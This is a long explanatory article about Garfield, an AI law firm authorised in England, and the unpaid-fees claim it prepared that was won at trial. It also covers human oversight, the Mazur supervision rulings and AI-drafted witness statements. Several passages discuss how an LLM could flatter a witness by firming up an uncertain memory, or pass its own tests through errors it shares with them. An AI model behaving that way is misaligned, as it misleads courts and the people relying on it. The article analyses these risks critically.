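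Simulated clients suit a process with so many branches because they can work through many combinations of debtor, document and response in parallel. A human tester would need weeks to try every combination. Since launch, the team has also used LLMs to review what real users do, find where something went wrong and work out what the user had wanted.

Testing with simulated clients can miss problems, though. A model playing a client will probably describe an invented debt more coherently than a plumber would describe a real one. If the simulated client and the software rely on similar models, they may also make the same mistakes, which the test would record as a success. Simulation also can't establish whether a real client's account of events is accurate.

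Nobody outside Garfield appears to have published a figure for the software's accuracy. At the launch, Young told Legal Futures that the firm could "track mathematically the quality of the results", but he gave no number. In April 2026 he told Thomas that it was comparatively rare for a lawyer to change anything the software had produced, again without a number. The SRA had told Young that performing at the level of a reasonably competent human would be more than good enough. That standard is sensible, but outsiders have no data to apply it. Customer reviews don't help much either, because the app store entry had only three in July 2026, all with five stars and one signed Philip Young.

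### Where the design is weak

The software works best with a written contract, a clear invoice and a debtor who has no real defence. Taquidir's case was much less suitable because it depended on an oral agreement. The client has to supply any term that nobody wrote down, and she may not know which details matter. The software prompts for the details it needs, but Long admitted that it can be "a bit myopic", steering people back to their debt claim whenever they wander off the subject. This keeps the conversation short, but a solicitor interviewing a client will sometimes learn the decisive fact from a digression, such as a remark that the customer's business partner was in the room when they agreed the price.

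Disputed facts are also difficult for the software. It can confirm from Companies House that the restaurant company exists, and from the studio's accounts that the invoice is unpaid, but it has no independent way to check whether the designs were any good. Neither does a human solicitor, but an experienced one may notice that a client's story seems weak and question her about it before the other side does. It is unknown whether the Garfield software does this well.

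Garfield's expert system may mishandle unusual defences. Lund warned that LawFairy's encoded rules may fail to recognise an exception, and that risk applies to any program of this kind. Garfield has also had few defended cases to learn from. Its founder says it had processed more than 600 claims by August 2026, according to The Lawyer Portal. If defendants contest 2% to 5% of claims, roughly 12 to 30 of those would have been defended, or fewer if many ended with a letter.

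Young told The Geek in Review that complexity rises more like an exponential curve than a straight line as claims grow, and that he would not be comfortable using the technology for much bigger ones. In Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts*, he also ruled out cases in which a court has to assess legal costs in detail. But a claim's value is an imperfect guide to its difficulty, because a £3,000 dispute over an oral promise, with a counterclaim, can be much harder than a £9,000 claim on a signed contract.

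Finally, the design depends on clients reading what they approve, but the product's main attraction is that it takes hardly any of their time. Young's favourite example on Litigating AI was a user who recovered about £7,000 after spending four minutes on the platform. The debtor paid after a single letter, and four minutes may well be enough to check one short letter, but it is nowhere near enough to check particulars of claim, an answer to a counterclaim and a set of witness statements. Xero's app store also advertises creating claims in bulk to clear a backlog of old debts, which gives a busy finance department even less reason to read each one. Anyone who signs court papers vouches for the facts in them, and can be in contempt of court if they sign without honestly believing those facts.

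## What Garfield prepared in the unpaid-fees case

Taquidir is a hospitality consultant. The fullest account of her dispute is *你的钱，可以讨回来了* (2026), a feature in China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), which interviewed her, Li and Young. She said she had been working through a friend's business. Because she trusted him, they never put their agreement in writing. When the arrangement ended, he refused to pay her for the last two months, which came to £5,000.

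According to One Essex Court, the barristers' chambers where Li practises, the two allegedly made their agreement at a bar in Kensington some years earlier. The parties disagreed about whether there was an agreement and, if so, what its terms were. Little is known about the defendant's version, but Li recalled that when the judge asked the defendant at the hearing whether the deal was that Taquidir would do the work for free, he said yes.

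Taquidir told China Newsweek that feeling taken advantage of hurt more than losing the money, and that he probably assumed she wouldn't pursue it. She first tried to settle out of court. Then she asked a lawyer friend, who told her the conventional route would be expensive and suggested Garfield.

### Her account of using the software

Taquidir first logged in to Garfield in July 2025. She answered a kind of questionnaire about which invoices she wanted to recover, what the two sides had agreed, and which parts of the agreement were oral and which she could support with emails. The last question was probably the most useful in her case, because it separated what she could prove in writing from what would depend on people's memories.

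She paid nothing at this stage, and liked not having to commit a large sum before she knew whether she would get her money back. English is not her first language, and she said she never felt embarrassed asking the same thing twice or asking what a sentence meant. A patient solicitor would have answered the same questions, but one charging by the hour would have billed her for the time. Taquidir is a satisfied customer who won her case, and clients who gave up halfway might describe the software differently.

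She filed her claim in November 2025, and the court set the hearing for May 2026, about six months later. The average wait before mediation became compulsory was roughly twice as long. The published accounts give no dates for the documents in between.

### £5,000 or £7,000

Most reports say Taquidir was owed £7,000 in fees, and *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* (Robbie, 2026) describes a single unpaid invoice worth "nearly £7,000". Taquidir's own figure for the missing pay was £5,000. The Lawyer Portal offers the only published explanation, that interest made up the difference, but gives no source or calculation.

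China Newsweek reports that Taquidir paid £455 to issue the claim. According to The Lawyer Portal, that is the fee for claims above £5,000 and up to £10,000. Her claim must therefore have been for more than £5,000, which fits a £5,000 debt plus interest.

Interest alone probably can't explain the whole gap. When Li discussed interest with China Newsweek, he described a debt 18 months overdue. If Taquidir's debt was that overdue and the rate was the 12% assumed in the earlier example, the interest would be £900. Adding the £70 fixed compensation for late payment and her two court fees, £455 for the claim and £345 for the hearing, would bring the total to £6,770, which journalists could reasonably have rounded to £7,000. This is a guess. The agreement was apparently several years old, so the debt may have been more than 18 months overdue, or the £5,000 may have been a rough figure.

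### The letter and the claim

Taquidir had no signed contract with a payment clause to quote in her letter before claim, so she had to describe a conversation. She supplied the invoices and her account of the deal, and Garfield drafted the letter from these and returned it to her to check. According to The Lawyer Portal, Garfield also dealt with the defendant's replies.

About four months passed between Taquidir's first login and the claim, although a debtor in a simple case should answer the letter within 14 days. None of the accounts explains the delay. The two sides may have been corresponding, or she may have been gathering documents or deciding whether to go on.

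The particulars of claim were harder to prepare. Under English court rules, someone suing on an oral agreement should set out the words that created it, who said them and to whom, and when and where. Only Taquidir could supply these details, so the software had to ask her for them and then arrange her answers so that a judge could see the agreement, the work, the missed payment and the sum due. A vague answer could have hurt her later, because the defendant's barrister could compare the particulars with what she said under questioning and ask why her account had changed.

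Garfield has not published the particulars of claim, so nobody outside the case can judge how well the software drafted them. The defendant had lawyers who could have attacked a badly drafted claim, and no report mentions an attempt to have it struck out, which is mild evidence that the drafting was adequate.

### The counterclaim

The defendant denied the debt and brought a counterclaim, which The Lawyer Portal puts at £1,500. The reason for the counterclaim is not public. Accounts differ on when he brought in lawyers. Solicitors Journal's *AI lawyer achieves historic court win* says a law firm represented him at every stage, while Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* mentions solicitors only in describing the counterclaim. SUD.UA's *AI Wins a Court Case for the First Time*, a Ukrainian legal site's summary of a Telegraph report, says the firm was from Manchester.

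The counterclaim meant that Taquidir could end up paying the man she was suing. Before that, the worst she risked was recovering nothing and losing what she had spent on fees. The table uses the reported figures and leaves out court fees and Garfield's charges.

| Her claim | His counterclaim | Result for Taquidir |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | Receives £7,000 |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Receives £5,500 |
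| Fails | Fails | Receives nothing |
| Fails | Succeeds | Pays £1,500 |

A counterclaim also makes it harder for a claimant to give up. She can normally drop a small claim and accept the loss of her fees. But a counterclaim can continue without the original claim, and if she doesn't answer it in time, the defendant can ask for a default judgment against her. He can also offer to drop his £1,500 counterclaim if she drops her £7,000 claim, which may tempt someone who is frightened of court.

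In a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, Taquidir said the counterclaim "was intended to intimidate me", but that she knew she had affordable and competent support. The judge dismissed the counterclaim. The dismissal does not show why the defendant brought it, because defendants who sincerely believe they are owed money also lose counterclaims.

PYMNTS's *For $500, an AI Beat 2 Lawyers in UK Court*, which relays Financial Times reporting, says the case went past the settlement stage only after the counterclaim, which forced it to trial. That is probably right about the negotiations, but legally the defendant's defence alone would have been enough to send it to trial.

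Taquidir now needed a written response to his defence and to the £1,500 counterclaim. It had to admit or deny each of his allegations, since a court may treat an ignored allegation as admitted. According to Legal Futures, the software analysed the counterclaim and drafted the response. She would have needed to supply the facts, such as what she had done for the business and whether anyone had complained at the time.

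This was probably the hardest drafting task before the witness statements, because the document had to answer whatever the defendant's solicitors had written. Garfield's designers could plan the steps for the earlier documents in advance.

### The questionnaire and mediation

The directions questionnaire was easier. Taquidir had to decide whose evidence would help and find out when those people were free. The software drafted the form from her answers.

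Seven witnesses took part in the case, according to SUD.UA. That is an unusually high number for a small claim. If Taquidir's four statements came from four different people, the defendant had three witnesses. If the court had allowed the usual hour, it would have had less than nine minutes for each witness, even with no time set aside for argument.

The compulsory telephone mediation should have come next, but none of the accounts of her case mentions it. It probably took place and failed, as might be expected in a dispute over an oral agreement. The court may also have exempted the case, or someone may have failed to attend.

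### 150 pages against five

One Essex Court lists disclosure among the tasks Garfield handled. Under the standard directions, both sides' documents were due by 30 April 2026, two weeks before the hearing.

Taquidir's documents had to make up for the missing contract. She told China Newsweek that she and the software put together about 150 pages of WhatsApp messages, bank records, invoices and forms. The documents ran from her first chat with the defendant to the email in which the two fell out. The bank records may have been especially useful, though the reports don't describe their contents. If they showed that the defendant had paid her for earlier months, it would have been difficult for him to argue that she had agreed to work for nothing.

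The software had advised her to explain everything that had happened from start to finish, because the judge would look at the evidence only on the day of the hearing. This is sensible advice for someone who has never prepared a case, although some judges do read the papers beforehand. However, it leads to a long file, and a judge with three hours and seven witnesses cannot study 150 pages closely. A solicitor might have cut the file to the thirty or so pages that supported the disputed points.

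According to Taquidir, the defendant and his lawyers produced five pages. This frightened her more than a thick file would have, because she wondered whether he was hiding decisive evidence. The count comes only from her, and it is unclear what she included. Statements from three witnesses would hardly fit into five pages, so she may have meant only the supporting documents.

The difference is also weaker evidence of the lawyers' quality than it seems. Taquidir had to prove that an agreement existed. A defendant who says that nobody promised to pay has much less to document, and the defendant here may have had no helpful messages to produce. Still, her file gave the judge a dated record to test both accounts against.

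### The witness statements

Garfield's software drafted four witness statements. There was no written contract, so these mattered more than anything else it wrote. A good statement would set out what the witness saw or heard, how they knew it, and which documents supported their account. It also had to be accurate enough to hold up under questioning by the defendant's barrister.

Li told China Newsweek that the statements were very detailed and were the most important part of the file. He said a lawyer normally has to meet a witness several times and then write the statement from notes. Garfield replaced at least some of those meetings with written questions and answers.

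The reports do not identify the witnesses other than Taquidir or explain whether they used Garfield themselves, so it is unclear how the software drafted their evidence. If Taquidir typed in what she thought a colleague would remember, the software was drafting the colleague's evidence from Taquidir's account, and the colleague would have had to correct it carefully before signing. There was less risk of a statement reflecting someone else's account if each witness answered the questions separately.

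An LLM that writes well can cause trouble with witness statements, because English courts want evidence in the witness's own words. The law firm CMS describes *Godwin v Godwin*, a 2026 High Court case in which two brothers disagreed about how to lay their father to rest. One brother and his ex-wife had put their draft statements through ChatGPT. Both said that it had not added, removed or rearranged any words, but the court never received the original drafts. The judge could not be sure whose words he was reading, so he treated their evidence with caution.

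The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil court rules, went further in an interim report. It suggested a declaration that AI had not generated the content of a trial witness statement, and it counts rephrasing as generating content. The Law Society supports the proposal and wants interim guidance against using AI to produce witness statements at all. A statement drafted the way Garfield appears to have drafted Taquidir's would probably not meet that standard.

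They did not have to meet it in Wandsworth, because the council's proposals are aimed at witness statements under stricter rules. CMS notes that the format is much less strict on the small claims track. Taquidir's side was also more open about using AI than the witnesses in *Godwin*, who had called ChatGPT a "digital assistant". Young told Legal Futures that Garfield's name was "all over the court papers", so the defendant's lawyers could have asked who had chosen the words.

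There is a reasonable argument for letting software do this work in small claims. A freelancer writing her first witness statement in a second language may leave out important facts, and she cannot afford a solicitor to help. Software that prompts her for them with good questions would help her a great deal. The risk is that a sycophantic LLM turns a hesitant memory into a firm one. A cautious design would keep a record of what each witness typed, which the *Godwin* witnesses did not have, so that a judge could compare it with the finished statement.

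### The bundle

Last, the software compiled the trial bundle. It arranged the court documents, statements and evidence, most of which Taquidir had already supplied, into a single PDF, which Li remembered as 150 to 200 pages long.

Garfield instructed Li shortly before the hearing, by which time Taquidir had decided not to argue the case herself. He received the bundle by email and found it more professional than he had expected. In a LinkedIn post quoted in The Independent's *AI lawyer wins UK court case in historic first* (2026), he called the papers "a solid foundation" for preparing his cross-examination and closing submissions. Li may have been inclined to praise the papers because Garfield had hired him and his side won, but he would also have been embarrassed in court if they had been poor.

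Li found one mistake, an incorrect interest calculation, and emailed Garfield to have it changed. He compared this to getting ChatGPT to correct its own error. The expert system should get this kind of sum right, so either a rule was wrong or the software was using a wrong figure or date. A wrong date seems more likely than a wrong rule in a debt-recovery product, because an oral agreement may leave it unclear when each payment fell due. China Newsweek does not report the size of the error or whether it had already appeared in the claim sent to the court.

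Li could correct a sum at that late stage, but he could have done little about a missing witness. If the court followed the standard timetable, both sides had exchanged their evidence two weeks before the hearing, so Li had to argue from the facts that Taquidir and the software had collected.

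## The hearing and the claim to be first

### Choosing a barrister

Garfield built its software to help clients speak for themselves in the rare cases that go to trial. In 2025 Young told the Law Gazette that if a claim reached the county court, the system would be there "to hold your hand". Taquidir used it for everything up to the hearing, but then decided to have a person speak for her. China Newsweek reports that she did not want to be seen struggling to argue in her second language.

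Young approached the clerks who manage barristers' work at One Essex Court, whom he knew from his years as a City litigator. They gave him the names of some junior barristers, Taquidir chose Li from the list, and Garfield instructed Li, according to Legal Futures.

Li had qualified in 2024 and was in his first year as a tenant, or permanent member, of the chambers. He told China Newsweek that his cases usually involve £50 million or more and run for years. Junior barristers seldom get to speak in cases of that size, so he keeps some time free for small claims he can run alone. He spent two days preparing this one.

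The barrister was more qualified than a £7,000 dispute would usually call for. Taquidir found him through contacts Young had made over a long career, and Garfield could hardly find barristers that way for thousands of customers. Because she used a barrister, the software's help for people who argue their own cases probably went unused in the only Garfield claim to reach trial.

### What the judge had to decide

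An oral agreement is as binding in English law as most written ones, but it is harder to prove. The judge had to decide whether Taquidir and the defendant had made an agreement and, if so, what they had agreed about pay. The test is what a reasonable person who heard the conversation and knew the background would have understood, not what either party privately intended.

The setting of a conversation can affect whether a court treats a promise as serious. In *Blue v Ashley*, a 2017 High Court case, a financial consultant claimed that in a London pub Mike Ashley, the founder of Sports Direct, had promised him £15 million if the company's share price reached £8. The judge accepted that Ashley had said something of the kind, but decided that nobody there could reasonably have taken it as a serious offer. Taquidir was claiming a far smaller sum for ordinary work, and a promise like that is easier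 to believe, even if it was made in a bar.

Taquidir had to prove her case on the balance of probabilities, which means persuading the judge that her account was more likely true than not. If the judge had thought the two accounts equally likely, Taquidir would have lost. The defendant had to prove his counterclaim to the same standard, so the judge could have rejected both claims.

A judge choosing between two accounts compares them with the documents, the parties' later behaviour and what people in their position would ordinarily do. The defendant said that Taquidir had agreed to work for free. Freelance consultants don't usually do that, but these two had been friends, and friends do each other favours. An arrangement to work for nothing is not normally a contract, because the other side promises nothing in return. This may explain how the defendant could dispute both whether there was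 an agreement and what its terms were.

### Three hours of evidence

Messages and bank records could show what happened before and after the conversation in the bar, but only the people who were there could describe the conversation itself. The judge therefore needed to hear from witnesses and assess their accounts under cross-examination, in which each side's barrister questions the other side's witnesses. Witnesses have to answer these questions unaided, even if another person or software drafted the written statements they signed.

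In a LinkedIn post quoted in Bar and Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial*, Young stressed that the hearing involved "numerous witnesses, extensive cross-examination and then a reserved judgment", unlike the usual one-hour hearing with a decision at the end. Even so, three hours is not long for seven witnesses and two barristers' speeches.

At a key point in the cross-examination, the judge asked the defendant about working for free. Li told China Newsweek that the question would look like a routine check of the facts on paper, but he could hear from the judge's tone, pauses and choice of words that she doubted the answer. An advocate who notices this can change how he presents the rest of his argument. Li thinks current AI could not do this, because it can't see that a witness is nervous or tell from a judge's body language whether an approach is working.

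He praised Garfield's papers as "more than sufficient for the purposes of this trial", according to Legal Cheek. But he wrote on LinkedIn that this was "not a case that could be won on paper", The Independent reported, and he told Legal Futures that advocacy was "a fundamentally human exercise".

Barristers have an obvious interest in saying that live evidence matters, but Taquidir's barrister is probably right that it mattered a great deal in a dispute about a conversation. It is less clear how much his own part mattered. The most telling question he recalled came from the judge, and small claims judges often question witnesses themselves when a party has no lawyer. Taquidir might have won with the same papers and no barrister, but she would have had to cross-examine a former friend in her second language, with his barrister sitting beside him.

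The judge reserved her decision. She later awarded Taquidir the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim.

### The dates

Computer Weekly and China Newsweek both date the hearing to 14 May. The Law Gazette, reporting in June, says that Taquidir received her award "earlier this month". The dates differ because the judge reserved judgment, hearing the evidence in May and deciding the case in June. The exact date of the judgment is not public, but it came 18 to 39 days after the hearing, between 1 June and 22 June, when Garfield announced the win.

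Several reports confused these events. Owens (2026), in *A British AI law firm just won a court case*, says that Garfield won "last month" and later refers to "the June 22 trial". Australasian Lawyer's *AI law firm wins at trial in a claimed world first* (2026), published the next day, says that Garfield won in open court both "last week" and "last month". HRD's *She skipped the lawyer, used AI, and won her case. Now what?* says that the court handed down the result on 22 June itself, which is possible but fits badly with the Law Gazette's wording. The writers most likely mistook the date of the announcement for the date of the event.

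### What nobody outside the case can see

Because the judgment is unpublished, outsiders don't know why the judge believed Taquidir. The WhatsApp messages, the other witnesses or the defendant's answer about free work may have settled it. The reason would affect how credit should be divided among the software, Li, the witnesses and the facts of the case. Mark Lewis, a lawyer at Stephenson Harwood, told Computer Weekly that the result validates Garfield's platform. The result does show that a claimant can take the software's papers through a contested trial and win, but a claimant with a strong case can also win with mediocre papers.

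The judge made no comment on the use of AI, which Young told Legal Futures he took "as a true compliment". But judges rarely remark on who drafted the papers, so her silence suggests only that nothing in them was bad enough to mention.

The reports also lack the defendant's account. They do not name him or his business, and none quotes him or his lawyers. He might say that both sides gave honest recollections and the judge preferred the other side's, or that his case was stronger than the coverage suggests.

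He does not appear to have appealed. About a week after the announcement, the City law firm Slaughter and May wrote that there was no public sign he intended to. A losing party normally has 21 days to ask for permission to appeal, so the ordinary deadline would have passed by mid-July even if the judgment came as late as 22 June. An appeal would have been difficult because appeal judges seldom overturn a trial judge's decision about which witness to believe.

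### Two versions of the "first"

In its announcement, quoted in Foot Anstey's *Garfield AI's first court victory*, Garfield called the case the first trial victory "achieved with the support of a regulated AI lawyer". One Essex Court was more careful. It wrote "AI law firm" instead of "AI lawyer" and said the case was only "understood to be" the first. Young went much further on LinkedIn, calling it "the first trial ever won by an AI lawyer against human opposition".

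The chambers' version is probably true. Garfield was the first firm of its kind that the SRA authorised, and according to China Newsweek, only one of its roughly 700 claims, Taquidir's, had reached trial by August 2026. LawFairy does not run debt claims. The trade press found no equivalent firm licensed in Canada, Australia or the United States. The Law Gazette mentioned "killjoys" who questioned the claim to be first, but gave no earlier example. However, that claim covers only contested trials in which a regulated AI firm prepared the case, and such firms had existed in England for barely a year.

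Young's version is inaccurate, most obviously because a barrister argued the case. One Legal Cheek reader wrote that "an AI drafted some documents and a barrister won the case". The law firm Foot Anstey said this was "not autonomous litigation".

If Garfield did a solicitor's work, it can share the credit for the win as a solicitor would. English solicitors' firms regularly announce that they have won cases in which a barrister did all the advocacy, and nobody accuses them of lying. But Garfield can't fairly claim the whole trial for an "AI lawyer". Young made much the same point in his press statement, where he said that "AI did not replace the judge, the barrister or the legal system". He also described the case to Legal Futures as a collaboration in which the software took the claim as far as "the front door of the court".

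"Lawyer" is also the wrong word, because the SRA authorised a firm, not a program. Garfield's chatbot said "I am not a lawyer" when the Law Gazette asked why it had become one.

### People who won with ordinary chatbots

If preparing the papers is enough for an AI to count as the winner, other AI tools have earlier claims than Garfield. Lynn White, a Californian tenant who was behind on her rent, lost a jury trial over her eviction. She then represented herself on appeal with help from ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service. Tangermann reports in *Woman Wins Court Case by Using ChatGPT as a Lawyer* that White overturned the eviction notice and avoided tens of thousands of dollars in penalties. White said she could never have won the appeal without AI.

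Gregory Baker, who taught computing at Macquarie University in Sydney, had his hearing on 12 May 2026, two days before Taquidir's. He wanted the university to treat him as a permanent part-time employee instead of a casual one. Monash Lens' *An ‘AI legal team’ has won its first case* describes how he used several paid AI agents to assemble his case, follow up references and anticipate the university's arguments. He won without a lawyer. The Australian Financial Review called this the first known success of its kind by a self-represented person, overlooking White.

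Neither case disproves Garfield's narrower claim. White won an appeal, Baker won at the Fair Work Commission, a tribunal rather than a court, and no regulated firm prepared either case. Baker was also far better than most people at managing AI agents. But White and Baker did without a barrister as well as a solicitor, so their cases show more than Taquidir's about how far AI can take a person without lawyers.

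There are probably many more such cases. In a speech reported by the Law Gazette, Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, said that people with a legal problem now turn first to ChatGPT or Copilot. Some of them must have won small claims against opponents with lawyers. The County Court does not routinely publish those judgments, and nobody counts which winners used a chatbot, so the first trial won with AI-written papers may well have taken place years ago without anyone noticing.

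### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay had made a bolder promise in January 2023, when its chief executive, Joshua Browder, announced on Twitter that "a robot will represent someone in a US courtroom" on 22 February. LawSites' *A bad week for DoNotPay and its robot lawyer* (2023) reproduces the post. NPR's *A robot was scheduled to argue in court* (2023) explains that a driver contesting a speeding ticket in California was to wear smart glasses that recorded the hearing. Language models would compose replies, and a small speaker would dictate them into the driver's ear.

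Browder dropped the idea within days. He said that several state bar associations, which regulate American lawyers, had threatened the company, and that one official had warned of up to six months in jail for practising law without a licence. Many American courts also forbid people to record hearings, which was a more basic problem for the plan.

If it had gone ahead, it would have come much closer than Taquidir's case to a trial argued by an AI. Garfield avoided both obstacles by getting authorisation first and having a barrister handle the hearing.

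The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, later also took action over DoNotPay's ordinary service, accusing the company of deceiving customers by advertising "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, the company promised to prepare small claims papers and a script for the hearing, but had never tested whether its legal features worked as well as a human lawyer or hired lawyers to check their quality. Someone who wanted to sue over an assault could describe it only in a "short phrase", and the service then produced a half-page demand letter.

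DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The final order, which the FTC approved in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also barred the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence to support the claim.

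Garfield asked Taquidir for far more than a short phrase, and a solicitor is responsible for its work. But Garfield too has published no test results, and one win with a barrister in court is weak evidence for calling its software an "AI lawyer".

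## Whether a lawyer checked the documents

Some reports of the Wandsworth win gave the impression that no lawyer looked at Taquidir's papers until her barrister received them. Robbie wrote that Garfield won "without a single lawyer overseeing the pre-trial work". Legal Cheek used almost the same phrase, but with "handling" instead of "overseeing". The difference matters because if software drafts a claim and a solicitor reads it before it goes to the court, the solicitor has overseen the drafting without handling it.

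Neither article gives a source. *AI law firm claims world's first courtroom victory*, a blog post from the compliance training company VinciWorks, claims the opposite, that legal professionals "retained responsibility for advocacy and oversight". It also gives no source. Foot Anstey wrote more cautiously that Garfield handled "much of the pre-trial work".

### What Young said, from May 2025 to April 2026

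Young is a better source because he described his firm's checks several times before the hearing. At the launch in May 2025, he said he was checking every document himself. The Law Gazette pointed out that this would not be practical if the system became popular, and Young told Legal Futures that he would move to a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in the results.

In the same interview he said law firms could offer Garfield to customers who wanted "a human overseen solution" and were wary of relying on AI alone. He was reading everything the software produced at the time, but the remark implied that customers who came to Garfield directly, as Taquidir did two months later, were getting a service with no human oversight. Remarks like this may have encouraged the later headlines.

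Taquidir started using the software in July 2025. In August, Jen Leonard, who co-hosts the American Arbitration Association podcast, introduced Young as the named solicitor who "reviews all the platform's outputs". Young was taking part and did not correct her. Taquidir filed her claim in November. The following February, the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report, used Garfield as its example of an AI law firm and stated that a human lawyer oversees all the firm's documents. The council gave no source, so it may have been repeating what the firm or the SRA had said.

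Young's last known statement before the hearing appeared on 20 April 2026, ten days before Taquidir's evidence was due under the standard timetable. He told Thomas that a lawyer checked any document created by an LLM before it went out. That would cover witness statements, but not a standard letter that the expert system had filled in without an LLM. Young added that Garfield was "rapidly reaching the point" where a human reviewer "might be more a risk factor than a benefit".

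### The evidence in Taquidir's case

No public statement seems to settle whether a lawyer read Taquidir's papers before they went to the defendant or the court. Slaughter and May list the documents that Garfield says it prepared for her, from the letter before claim to the trial bundle, but do not say who reviewed them.

A lawyer probably read at least some of the documents. If Garfield followed the practice Young described in April, someone checked the witness statements. Even if the firm had already moved to sampling, Young had planned to concentrate on defended claims. Hers was defended, had a counterclaim and was the only one heading for trial. Young also helped to find her barrister, so he knew about the case.

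The workload was also manageable. There were roughly 700 claims between the launch and August 2026, about two new ones per working day, and few became complicated.

On the other hand, the bundle Li received contained a wrong interest calculation. If a solicitor reviewed it, he missed the mistake, perhaps because he was reading for legal gaps and did not redo the sums.

Reports differ on the firm's size, which affects how much checking seems possible. The Law Gazette called Garfield a five-employee start-up, while Legal Futures reported a team of around 15, including four solicitors and a barrister. Both can be right, because the larger figure seems to count three consultant solicitors as well as Young. However, nobody has said how many hours the consultants work or whether they review documents, so we can't conclude from the larger figure that four solicitors were checking claims.

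"Human oversight" can mean several things, and the evidence for each is different.

| Human involvement | Garfield's general practice | Taquidir's case |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Software drafts from the client's facts | Software drafted the pre-trial papers, according to the published accounts |
| Review before issue | Young described it in 2025 and 2026 | Likely, but nobody has confirmed it |
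| Sampling afterwards | Young planned it in May 2025 and has announced no start date | Unknown |
| Legal responsibility | Named solicitors, mainly Young | The same solicitors were responsible |

A solicitor who reads Taquidir's particulars of claim before the software files them can catch a missing fact in time to help her. If he reads them a month later as part of a sample, it may be too late for her, but he may still find a faulty rule in the software before it affects later claims.

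### Mazur and the right to delegate

A solicitor can be responsible for a claim without doing the work on it, but in 2025 and 2026 the courts disagreed about how much of that work he may leave to others. The dispute began, like Taquidir's, with a claim for unpaid fees, this one by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys against Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart. According to Taylor Wessing's *Who can do what in litigation* (2026), a second firm, Goldsmith Bowers, issued the claim through Money Claims Online. Peter Middleton, who had no practising certificate, signed the particulars of claim, which led to a challenge that he was conducting litigation unlawfully.

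On 16 September 2025 the High Court ruled that people without authorisation could not conduct litigation, even under a solicitor's supervision. They could only support a solicitor who was conducting it. According to Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment*, the decision alarmed the profession because it suggested that routine delegation inside law firms might be a crime.

Taquidir filed her claim two months later, while that ruling was still in force. The ruling concerned human staff and did not settle how the law treats software. But if a trained employee could not run a claim under supervision, it was hard to see why software should be able to. The natural answer is that software is a tool, like a word processor, and the solicitor who uses it is conducting the litigation himself. That argument is convincing if he reads and approves each document, but much less so if the software sends out hundreds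 he has never seen.

The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives, which represents another branch of the profession, appealed and won on 31 March 2026 in the Court of Appeal case *Julia Mazur and another -v- Charles Russell Speechlys LLP, and others* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal confirms unauthorised individuals can lawfully perform tasks* explains that an unauthorised person may now do work that amounts to conducting litigation, as long as they do it on behalf of an authorised individual who keeps responsibility for it. The law then treats the authorised individual as the one conducting the litigation.

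The authorised individual must also direct, manage, supervise and control the work properly. Civil Litigation Brief's *Mazur Matters 58* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the right degree of supervision "will always depend on the circumstances" and that the details are for the regulators. Legal Futures' *CA clarifies Mazur ruling after Law Society application* (2026) reported on 23 April that the court had amended its ruling, after the Law Society applied to it, to make clear that inadequate supervision does not expose law firms to criminal liability. The amendment makes out of date a warning in *Mazur Matters 58*, published on 7 April, that both people would commit an offence if the supervision was inadequate.

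By analogy, the appeal ruling suggests that Young can conduct a claim through a program, provided he remains responsible and supervises it properly. He may not have to read every document, since a reminder about an undisputed invoice needs less supervision than a witness statement in a contested case. But a solicitor who let a program work under his name and never looked at its output would probably not be supervising it.

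A court could still decide that software needs different supervision from staff. A junior employee can notice that something looks odd and ask about it, whereas a program may carry on without asking. The SRA would probably have to decide first what supervision is adequate, and it does not appear to have published how much review it expects from Garfield.

In the Law Gazette, Akber Datoo read *Mazur* alongside the recent cases on AI misuse and compared the lawyer to a fuse, which absorbs the failure when the system is under strain but does not direct the current. This describes well what could go wrong at a firm like Garfield. Young answers for every document, but this protects clients much better if he also has the time and information to stop a bad one.

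### The witness's own words

Witness statements are the hardest documents for a solicitor to check, because a fluent, plausible statement may still differ from what the witness remembers. English court rules are meant to prevent this. Under Practice Direction 32, which applies generally in the civil courts, a statement should be in the witness's own words if practicable, according to the Civil Justice Council's interim report.

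Practice Direction 57AC sets stricter rules for trials in the Business and Property Courts, which hear larger commercial disputes. A lawyer there may draft a witness statement, but it should not go beyond the record of what the witness said, and the lawyer should avoid leading questions. The *White Book*, the standard commentary on the court rules, concludes that the emphasis on the witness's own words "generally appears to preclude any use of generative AI in drafting them".

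The rule about leading questions is relevant to software that interviews people. Taquidir was claiming £5,000 for two months' work, or £2,500 a month. An open question such as "What did he say about pay?" requires the witness to remember the figure, whereas "Did he agree to pay you £2,500 a month?" gives it to her, and if she types "yes" she may later believe that she recalled it herself. Garfield has not published the questions its software asks witnesses.

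These rules did not bind Taquidir's side. Part 27, which governs small claims, excludes the general rules on evidence in Part 32 except for the court's power to control the evidence. Practice Direction 32 supplements those excluded rules, and 57AC applies only in the Business and Property Courts. The software could therefore draft her four statements without breaching either practice direction, though the judge could have given them less weight if they sounded unlike the people who signed them. Solicitors still have a duty not to mislead the court on every track.

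A solicitor who reads only the finished statement can check that it covers the right points. But to tell whether an LLM turned "I think he said monthly" into "he agreed to pay me monthly", the solicitor has to compare the statement with what the witness typed or said. If a lawyer did review Taquidir's statements, the value of the review depended largely on whether the lawyer made that comparison.

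Judges have had similar concerns about witnesses who use AI to prepare for questioning. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026) describes a rape trial at Lewes Crown Court in which the only prosecution witness had AI-generated practice cross-examination questions and suggested answers on their phone. The trial judge treated this as coaching and stopped the case. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision, partly because the jury could see the material and compare the witness's answers with it. Lady Justice King nevertheless said that courts should firmly discourage witnesses from preparing this way.

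That is a criminal case with far higher stakes, but the reasoning also applies to a claim for an unpaid invoice. AI help does less damage when the court can see what the AI contributed.

### The Civil Justice Council's final report

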